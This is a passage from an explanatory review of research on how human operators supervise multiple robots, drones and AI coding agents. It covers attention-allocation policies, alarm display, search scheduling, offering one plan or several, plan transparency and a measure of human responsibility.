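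The resulting policy gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, when people had often sent too many. In minutes two to five, it favoured jobs the robots could not do themselves over improving the robots' routes. It also gave high priority to replanning in the first minute, which the researchers couldn't explain. The model predicted that operators with eight robots who followed the policy would collect at least one more token, lose fewer than half as many robots, and score nearly three points more.

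### Three ways to choose the next robot

Crandall and colleagues then tested the policy on 12 people, none of whom had used RESCU before. Each person ran one eight-robot mission in each of three modes, in varying order.

| Mode | How the next robot is chosen | Choices that matched the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator clicks on any robot | About 50% |
| Guided | The same, but the computer highlights the robots it recommends | About 60% |
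| Automatic | The operator clicks "Next" and the computer selects a robot | Over 95% |

Random choices would have matched about 30 per cent of the time. In the automatic mode, the match was not perfect because operators could switch off the recommendation for a particular robot.

The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest in the automatic mode, although the differences were not statistically significant (F(2, 33) = 0.50, *p* = 0.609). This test treats the 36 missions as if a different person had run each one. Comparing each person's three scores would usually be more sensitive, so the nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the modes are equally good.

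Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided mode best, and eight liked the automatic mode least. If people had picked their favourites at random, eight or more would have agreed on the same mode about 6 per cent of the time. Many were frustrated that in the automatic mode they could not go to the robot they wanted. But participants reported a lower workload in that mode than in the guided mode (*p* = 0.002) or the manual mode (*p* = 0.020).

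Three-quarters of the participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, and one ignored them completely. Several others said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. For them, the recommendations were useful as an alarm even when the ranking was doubtful.

### Why the predictions failed

Operators in the automatic mode took about 1.6 seconds longer to serve each robot than in the manual mode, and about a second longer than in the guided mode. Crandall and colleagues think this was because the computer sometimes gave operators a robot they had not been thinking about, and they first had to work out what that robot was doing. An operator who needs 12 seconds per robot can serve 40 in eight minutes, but only 35 if each one takes 1.6 seconds longer.

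The researchers had assumed in their model that changing the policy would not affect interaction times. Once they entered the longer times, the model's predictions for the automatic mode agreed with the results. The model could therefore describe a mission after the fact, but did not predict how imposing the policy would change the operator's behaviour.

A separate error arose because a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. The faster searches raised scores, so they don't explain why the automatic mode did no better than the others, but they made the original predictions wrong for every mode. The researchers had to update the search times before they could test the model fairly. The update changed the best policy's predicted score, but the same policy still ranked first.

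Crandall and colleagues concluded that models of this kind should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Citing Simon, they also recommended seeking policies that are "good enough" instead of optimal. An operator who can ignore a recommendation has some protection when something changes, such as a scroll wheel. But their stronger claim, that models which dictate attention are likely to fail, rests on one model and one simulator.

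The experiment doesn't show that guidance improves performance either. Scores in the guided mode were not significantly better than those in the manual mode, where the computer gave no recommendations. Guidance also changed only about one choice in ten, so even an excellent policy would have had little chance to improve scores. If the policy was mediocre, as most participants thought, ignoring it may have been sensible.

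The case for guidance in RESCU therefore rests on people's preferences and the model's fragility. Preferences may differ in other settings: in an experiment where people and robots divided up work, people preferred to let the robot do the scheduling because it scheduled better. The automatic mode's lower workload could also matter more on a long shift than it did over eight minutes.

### One alarm at a time

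If operators can follow instructions without losing efficiency, an aid that imposes the mathematically best order should beat one that lets them choose. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, using two simulated search-and-rescue experiments, each with results from 30 people. Operators had to look for victims in the robots' camera images and free robots that failed.

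In the first experiment, with six robots, all the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. Operators did the task without alarms, with all the alarms visible, and with only the oldest alarm visible until they had dealt with it. The number of victims found did not differ significantly among the three conditions. But operators who could see all the alarms selected a robot sooner after a victim appeared on its camera than operators who saw one alarm at a time (*p* = 0.041).

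The second experiment used eight robots, whose failures took different lengths of time to fix. One version of the aid showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair time. Repairing failures in that order completes the most repairs.

| Average per 15-minute session | Free choice | Shortest repair first | Oldest alarm first | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 0.006 |
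| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 | < 0.001 |
| False victim reports | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.014 |

People tended to fix more failures when the imposed order put the shortest repair first than when it put the oldest alarm first (*p* = 0.057). But the best imposed order was no better than letting people choose. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch between tasks less efficiently when they haven't chosen the next one themselves, and that they have to regain situation awareness each time.

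Another explanation is that the aid also hid the other alarms. Operators who saw one alarm at a time had less information as well as less choice, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. An aid could highlight the robot that the operator must attend to but leave the other alarms visible.

Free choice also had drawbacks. People with free choice left more victims unmarked, perhaps because choosing robots took more of their attention. However, they found about the same number of victims (*p* = 0.896), so their robots had probably also passed more victims. They reported more frustration than people with either imposed order (*p* = 0.038 and *p* = 0.004), whereas in RESCU the automatic mode frustrated people. Designers therefore can't assume that operators will always resent having the computer choose.

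### Planning around a fallible searcher

An operator can attend to a vehicle at the right time and still fail to find the target in its images. Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings accounted for this in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*. They used earlier experiments to estimate how likely an operator was to find the target in searches of different lengths, and found that longer searches succeeded less often. Their planner then looks for the schedule with the highest expected reward, much as SCOUT's planner does.

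| Task | Search time | Reward | Chance of success (%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.4 | 59 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 64 | 5.1 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 78 | 6.9 | 36 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 96 | 3.1 | 22 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 118 | 7.4 | 11 | 0.8 |

With 250 time units available, a planner that assumes every search succeeds chooses tasks 3 and 5, worth 14.3 points. Their expected reward is about 3 points, because the operator will probably not find the target in task 5. A planner that allows for failure chooses tasks 1, 2 and 3, with an expected reward of about 5 points.

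Long searches may fail because the images are difficult, not because the operator has searched for too long. The estimates can therefore help a planner choose among images, but they do not show that stopping an operator early would improve accuracy. Their uncertainty also matters in longer missions, where shifting the estimated curve within its margin of error changed which tasks the planner recommended.

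In simulations, the planner's schedules earned about 5 to 20 per cent more than those of an imaginary operator who always took the most rewarding task that fitted into the time left. A real operator might do better or worse. Bertuccelli and colleagues designed an experiment in which people would schedule searches unaided, receive a schedule they could change, or receive one they had to accept, but the paper gives no results from it.

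Search times vary too, so a schedule that fits on average can run late. In *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, Bertuccelli and Cummings sampled many possible sets of search times and penalised each schedule for its worst overrun. Over 1,000 simulations, the cautious schedule this produced averaged 14.99 points with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 16.99 and 2.25 for the ordinary schedule. In a set of simulations, the ordinary schedule ran over time in 16.8 per cent of cases.

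As with the two targets in SCOUT, the better choice depends on how many points the mission needs. The cautious schedule would almost always reach 14 points but almost never 17.

An operator can also set a difficult image aside and return to it later. Bertuccelli and Cummings tested this option with people in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks* (2012). They found that it can improve accuracy and shorten the average search, but that operators may need more help to use it well. That help could include advice on when to give up on an image, which none of the attention policies in RESCU provided.

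### Supervising software agents

Programmers who run several AI coding agents at once face the same choice of which one to help next. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 such programmers, most of whom usually ran two to four agents. The programmers consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle until its programmer happened to check it.

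The researchers built a dashboard on which an agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs attention. The user decides whether to respond, as in RESCU's guided mode. Sixteen developers worked on one project with the tool and another without it, for 20 minutes each. With the tool, they completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

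These results are more favourable to guidance than those from RESCU, but the tool did more than direct attention. It also planned the work, warned about tasks that would change the same file, and kept summaries of each agent's progress, so we can't tell how much the blinking cards contributed. Participants did not have to review the code, so they may have finished faster without catching the agents' mistakes. No version of the tool chose an agent for the developer, so the study compared guidance with no guidance and did not test dictation.

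A good policy may also differ between people. *Attune* (2026) recorded where people looked while watching several robots, asked them to explain what had drawn their attention, and found that their gaze patterns varied. In RESCU, the model predicted that people much slower or faster than average at the map search should follow different policies, although everyone in the experiment received the same one.

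Some requests for help may not need an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person's attention and can look for missing information themselves, even after asking for help. An agent can keep working while the person answers, but searching takes time from its other work. If one agent could find its answer in a minute and another could never find its own without help, a person with time for only one question might do better to help the second, even if the first had waited longer.

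## Should the computer offer one plan or several?

An operator who has turned to the right vehicle still has to decide what it should do next. The computer could recommend one plan, offer a short list or show every plan it has found. A short list is a compromise between the other two, but someone has to decide which plans to include.

### Keeping every option within a margin

The simplest short list is the near-optimal set, which contains every option whose score is within a stated margin, ε, of the best. If the best route scores 100 points and ε is 10 per cent, the list contains every route that scores at least 90. Unlike a satisficing set with fixed thresholds, this list is never empty, even when no route is good enough for the mission.

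When one decision follows another, small losses can add up. Suppose an aircraft photographs four targets in turn, and the best option at each target earns 100 points. At each target, the planner adds each option's points to the most the aircraft could earn at later targets, and lists the option if that total is within 10 per cent of the best possible from that target onward.

| Target | Most points still obtainable | Loss the rule allows | Points from the worst listed option |
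|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 300 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

An operator who takes the worst listed option every time earns 300 points instead of 400. Each choice is within 10 per cent of the best available at the time, but the mission loses 25 per cent of its possible points. The 10 per cent limit holds only if every later choice is the best one, and the later lists also include worse options.

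Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, solve this problem by assuming the worst about the user. A non-deterministic policy lists one or more permitted actions for every situation. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × the average over *s*′ of min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *R* is the average immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. The minimum is taken over the actions *a*′ permitted in *s*′, which represents a user who always picks the worst of them. A policy is acceptable if, in every situation, its worst case is at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value.

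With ε at 10 per cent, any choices from the four lists must total at least 360 points. The planner can ensure this by listing only options worth at least 90 points at each target. Milani Fard and Pineau call such a policy "conservative". It permits an action if the action's reward, plus (1 − ε) times the best possible future value, is at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value now. At the first target, the reward plus 270 must be at least 360.

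The planner could instead permit a 60-point option at the first target and only 100-point options at the other three. This also guarantees 360 points, but the extra freedom at the first target leaves the operator less freedom at the others. The planner can't combine the two policies, because an operator could then earn 60 points at the first target and 90 at each of the others, a total of 330.

Milani Fard and Pineau look for the acceptable policy that permits the most actions. They start from the conservative policy and add actions one at a time, abandoning a branch as soon as its worst case is too low. They reason that any acceptable policy could also include all the conservative actions. The four targets are a counterexample, since a policy that permits the 60-point option can't also permit the 90-point options later. If the first target had many 60-point options, the search could miss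 the largest acceptable policy.

The method was also tried on data from a trial of depression treatments with more than 4,000 patients. The reward was remission, and the model had 304 combinations of situation and treatment. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second stage, the policy listed one treatment at a margin of 1 per cent, two at 1.5 per cent and four at 2 per cent. The search took about 3.5 seconds at 1 per cent but two minutes at 2 per cent, too slow for an operator with a minute to decide.

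The guarantee holds whichever permitted actions the operator chooses, but it applies to the average score, so bad luck can still bring a single mission below 360 points. A planner can use the same reasoning for safety by permitting an action only if the aircraft can still get home, whichever permitted actions follow. With 50 minutes of fuel, it could permit a 15-minute flight to a target 20 minutes from base, but not a 35-minute flight to the same target, which would leave only 15 minutes of fuel for the return.

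### Plans that differ from each other

A list of high-scoring plans may contain the same plan several times with small changes. Here are four invented plans for three aircraft.

| Plan | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 | Score | Assignments that differ from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Ridge | Harbour | Town | 100 | 0 |
| F | Ridge | Harbour | Bridge | 99 | 1 |
| G | Ridge | Bridge | Town | 98 | 1 |
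| H | Harbour | Town | Bridge | 95 | 3 |

The three best plans all send aircraft 1 to the ridge. If the operator knows that fog is forming there, a list of them doesn't help. Plan H scores 5 points lower than Plan E but avoids the ridge.

A planner can find a plan like H through a method called modelling to generate alternatives. It first finds the best score, then considers only further plans that score within a set margin of it. From these, it picks the one that differs most from the plans already on the list. With a margin of 5 per cent, a list of two would contain E and H.

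*MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) proposes showing people a few alternatives that differ from each other, instead of several similar ones, for complex problems that a model captures only in part. It gives arguments and experimental evidence that a person and a computer together decide better this way. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) adds a reason based on satisficing. People usually reject a plan because they dislike something about it, not because it is slightly worse than the optimum, and a very similar plan will probably have the same fault.

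The result depends on how the planner measures the difference between plans. If aircraft 1 and 2 are identical, swapping their targets changes two assignments but nothing that matters to the operator. A better measure might count changes in the targets visited, the areas crossed or the order of arrival.

Energy planners also use the method. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found ways to reach net-zero emissions that cost nearly the same but required very different energy systems. One relied more on capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air, and another used more electricity and more carbon capture and storage. The researchers grouped many near-optimal plans and picked a representative from each group. They warn that the selection can be biased unless the search covers the near-optimal plans thoroughly. Planning software that has to answer within seconds may not have time for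 such a thorough search.

### Do people choose better from a shorter list?

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their lists in a web game. Players had ten clicks in a version of Wikipedia to reach as many pages as possible that contained a target word. For one group, the computer highlighted words that its policy permitted at a margin of 10 per cent. The table shows the average number of successful pages.

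| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | *p*, people with and without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Each human group had between 67 and 123 players. For the first three words, people with hints did better than people alone or the computer alone. For "animal", the computer did much worse than people, and its hints made no significant difference. The evidence is moderate because only the result for "marriage" stays significant, and barely, after a standard correction for four tests. The researchers also chose seven target words but could not collect enough data for three.

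*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test in which players had to choose from the list. The test used a game in which a fire spreads at random through a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

An AI system trained on the game gives every burning tile a value, which the researchers scale to between 0 and 1. The player can pick only tiles whose value is within ε of the best, and the rest appear faded. When ε is 0, the AI in effect makes the choice, and when ε is 1, the player can pick any burning tile. The researchers also give every tile except the best a small random boost. This makes average results change smoothly with ε, so results at one ε help predict results at nearby ones, and finding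 the best ε takes fewer games.

The 1,600 participants played ten games each. The best results came with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best value, players' average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of people without help and 2.31 per cent higher than that of the AI alone. The differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.01).

The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so these percentages are reductions in losses. If the AI alone lost 40 tiles, players with the list would lose about 39 and players without help about 56. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the AI, and the players' own choices added a little more. The researchers picked the best ε from the same games they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Testing a new group of players with ε fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate.

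Neither experiment gave people a single recommendation they could accept or reject, so the results don't show that a list is better than one plan. They also don't show whether the restriction helped in the fire game. Players might have done just as well if they could also have picked faded tiles.

The fire game's result would apply to vehicle supervision only if several conditions were met. The planner's scores would have to be reliable enough that it rarely discards the plan the operator needs. That is easier in a game where the score covers everything that matters than on a mission where the score may omit something important, such as fog forming on a ridge. The operator would also have to choose better from the list than the planner does, while attending to other vehicles. An aircraft would keep flying during that choice, whereas the fire in the game did not advance until the player's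 next move.

Setting ε would take many missions too. In one demonstration based on the recorded results, the search for the best value used a budget of 30,000 games. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 missions would take 7,500 hours. Researchers could simulate the operator instead, but they would need to know how real operators choose. Finally, the method is designed to maximize average reward, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses would also need to account for safety.

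### One plan, four or eight

US Air Force researchers have studied the length of the list more directly, in work connected to a control station called IMPACT. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes the station. The operator calls a play, and software assigns vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. In evaluations, operators used IMPACT to manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

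To compare plans, the researchers used a chart with a vertical axis for each attribute, such as time or fuel. Each plan is a coloured line that crosses each axis at the plan's value for that attribute. An operator can see, for example, that the plan with the most points also burns the most fuel.

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019), in *Presentation of Autonomy-Generated Plans*, gave participants a series of tasks with eight possible plans each. The plans differed in points, time, fuel and the chance of detection by the enemy. A chart showed either the plan with the most points, the four plans with the most points, four plans that were each best on a different attribute, or all eight. Showing only one plan was significantly less effective than the other displays. Those three did not clearly differ from each other, so the experiment did not show that four different plans are better than four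 high-scoring ones. But participants could look up the details of all eight plans at any time, with no time limit, which could have hidden a difference.

A follow-up experiment gave 12 people at an Air Force base 30 seconds for each choice. They saw one, four or eight plans and could still look up the rest. One version of the planning software considered all four attributes, and another ignored the chance of detection.

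People chose fastest when they saw four plans and slowest when they saw one (*p* < 0.001 for the effect of the display). With one plan, they spent time looking up the others. When the software ignored detection, they also scored lower with one plan than with four (*p* = 0.05). When the software considered everything, the enemy detected vehicles more often if people saw all eight plans than if they saw one (*p* = 0.002) or four (*p* = 0.013). Seven of the 12 people preferred four plans, four preferred eight, and one person's preference depended on the software.

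Participants' choices matched the software's top recommendation only about 35 per cent of the time. Several said they didn't trust it, and many wanted to know how much weight it gave each attribute. A single recommendation saves little time for operators this sceptical because they want to see the alternatives anyway. It might work better for operators with good reason to trust the software.

Roth and Schulte compared offering one plan with offering several in a study of ten military helicopter pilots. Each pilot flew six simulated missions of about 10 to 15 minutes, supported by three unmanned aircraft. Other units, such as a convoy, asked to borrow an aircraft, and the pilot had to fit the request into the mission plan. In some missions the pilot did this by hand. In others, the computer either offered a range of workable plans without rating them or proposed the one it rated best. The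 table shows how the averages changed compared with planning by hand.

| Measure | Several alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request | 29% shorter | 34% shorter |
| Workload rating | 12% higher | 12% lower |
| Error in recalling where the aircraft were | 3% smaller | 25% larger |
| Area in which pilots thought an aircraft might be | 21% smaller | 30% larger |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. They fit the idea that comparing plans takes effort but helps pilots remember what they decided. With one proposal, pilots answered quickly but seemed to know less about where their aircraft were. Part of the time saved may come simply from not having to use the buttons for planning by hand, which were far apart.

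The computer could also offer the pilot a short list of different plans, with the best one for each of the three aircraft. Roth and Schulte built this version but ran out of time to test it. It would have been the closest match to the short lists that Brill and colleagues recommend. The schedule comparison display in OPS-USERS doesn't provide the missing test, because only one of its three schedules was a new proposal from the planner.

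### Explaining the plans

Even a list of two plans can mislead an operator who doesn't know how the computer chose them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested a planning agent that offered a first and a second choice for every mission, with three levels of explanation. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and in three of them the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

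Performance and trust rose as the agent explained more. Workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found that explanations required extra time and effort. Every participant saw two plans, so the experiment supports explaining the plans in a list but doesn't show whether offering a list is better than offering a single plan.

In a similar experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose whether to accept plan A or switch to plan B. The computer's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. People made better use of the advice when the display showed how the computer had made its calculations. Showing the computer's confidence did not improve accuracy. One possible reason is that operators can use a confidence figure to decide whether to check a plan, but not to work out which part to check.

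Other evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a related interface, found that performance improved when the interface showed uncertainty, but the interface seemed less usable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found signs that people perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals, but the effects varied with the task and the type of information.

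More trust helps only if operators still reject bad plans. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and others with a simulated drone swarm. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and made more correct rejections when their trust came from explanations. An explanation that only praised the recommended plan could instead encourage automation bias.

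When the computer offers several plans, the most useful explanation may be how they differ. The display could show that plan E scores 5 points more than plan H but needs clear weather on the ridge. An operator who knows there is fog on the ridge would then see at once why to choose H.

### Showing limits instead of ranks

A display can show the limits within which any plan would be acceptable, instead of ranking plans. This is one use of ecological interface design, an approach that builds knowledge of the work into the display. The five search routes from earlier sections show the difference. The ranking below weights coverage and risk equally, and the limits are at least 50 per cent coverage and at most 30 per cent risk.

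| Route | Rank by score | Coverage compared with the minimum | Risk compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 40 points above | **10 points over** |
| Q | 2 | 10 points above | 2 points under |
| P | 3 | **10 points below** | 20 points under |
| S | 4 | 5 points above | **5 points over** |
| T | 5 | 45 points above | **50 points over** |

An operator who sees only the ranking would probably choose R. With the limits on the screen, the operator can see that only Q meets both and that R would need permission for another 10 points of risk. The operator can also judge their own route against the limits without asking the planner to score it.

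Limits alone don't show which acceptable route is best, so if ten routes met both limits, the operator would still have to compare them. Limits can also depend on each other, as when a stronger headwind reduces both the fuel left and the area an aircraft can search. The computer could reasonably display the limits, rank only the plans that meet them, and separately mark plans that narrowly miss a limit. The Air Force experiments with one, four and eight plans did not compare rankings with limits, so they can't show which works better.

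Small design choices also affect how quickly people can read such a display. In *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (2015), Behymer, Ruff and colleagues compared a bar chart with a pie chart. Both showed how far a plan had departed from its intended values, which had different units, ranges and priorities. The 12 participants found information faster on the bar chart and preferred it. The experiment did not test whether they then made better decisions.

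Interviews with people who work with unmanned systems suggest why limits and goals might be useful. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts in four groups, using each group's results to prepare for the next. They concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs and would probably serve future supervisors worse. Today's operators watch vehicles and sensors, but someone in charge of several missions will need to follow goals, tasks and progress. A supervisor can't tell from a list of each vehicle's speed and fuel whether the mission is still likely to succeed.

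Cook and Smallman asked the experts about tasks and automation rather than which displays they liked, because people's intuitions about displays are often wrong. That is also a good reason to be cautious about the preference for four plans in the Air Force experiment. But the interviews are limited too, because the experts knew today's vehicles and could only predict what supervising many at once would require, since that job did not yet exist.

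### Who decides what to leave out?

In the fire game, the researchers chose the margin that gave the best average result. For the depression treatments, Milani Fard and Pineau suggest giving doctors the whole table. A doctor could use a small margin when relying mainly on the computer and a larger one when relying more on their own assessment. On a military mission, a commander could set the largest loss an operator may accept, and the operator could ask for a longer or shorter list within that limit.

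A wider margin doesn't always include the plan the operator needs. If the planner's formula ignores fog, a plan that avoids the ridge may score 20 per cent less than the best, and a margin of 5 or 10 per cent would still exclude it. The operator has to add "avoid the ridge" as a constraint, but may not think to do so if the list looks complete.

Showing only E, F and G would suggest that the operator has a free choice, although all three plans send an aircraft to the ridge. The display could state what the listed plans have in common and show the best plan that lacks it. The fire game kept the excluded tiles on the screen, so players knew what they couldn't choose, but it didn't explain why. Roth and Schulte's pilots had more control, because they could reach any workable plan by telling the computer which aircraft should take a request and where the request should go in the schedule. This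 takes time, but an operator needs to do it only when the computer's proposal is unsuitable.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much of a decision remains with the person. They define the person's share of causal responsibility as

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*),

where *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the computer's output. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the computer's output is known. Suppose the computer recommends "yes" half the time, and the person agrees equally often whether it recommends "yes" or "no".

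| How often the person agrees | Person's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The measure describes only a person's influence, so a high score doesn't mean they took care. Somebody who ignores the computer and tosses a coin gets 100 per cent, while somebody who checks every recommendation thoroughly and always agrees gets 0. Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal share from legal and moral responsibility.

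Douer and Meyer tested their predictions in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with people's actual influence and with their own ratings of it. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system, because they relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than they should have. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee a meaningful contribution.

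The experiments used yes-or-no choices, but the formula can also describe a short list. Suppose that over many missions an operator ends up choosing each of eight plans equally often, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. If the computer narrows the choice to four plans and the operator is equally likely to pick any of them, 2 bits remain, so the operator's share is two-thirds. The share falls to one-third with two plans and to zero with one. These figures depend only on the number of plans. An operator choosing between E and F would have the same share as one choosing between E and H, though only the second could keep the aircraft away from the fog.

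The computer can also present arguments from more than one point of view, to bring out what a list does not show. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) proposes three advisers, covering safety, ethics and regulation, for operators of drone swarms in emergencies. Each adviser is a language model with instructions based on published standards. When conditions change, the system selects the relevant advisers, asks them for guidance and summarises their answers for the operator.

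In one of the three test scenarios, a drone had five minutes of battery left and might have to land on a neighbour's lawn. The safety adviser recommended either delivering the payload quickly or landing safely, while the ethics adviser warned against filming private property. The regulatory adviser said the drone should avoid restricted property, but also recommended monitoring the battery, which is a safety matter. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang report that the advisers kept to their own subjects, but here two of them overlapped, and duplicate advice takes up the operator's time when only five minutes remain.

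The advisers also disagreed in one scenario. The ethics adviser recommended turning the cameras off to protect privacy, and the regulatory adviser recommended keeping them on to maintain a record. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see such disagreement as a strength because it shows the operator a conflict. But if the software summarized both recommendations as "use cameras with care", the operator would not know there was a choice to make. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang have not yet tested the system with operators, so nobody knows whether the extra viewpoints improve decisions or only give the operator more to read.
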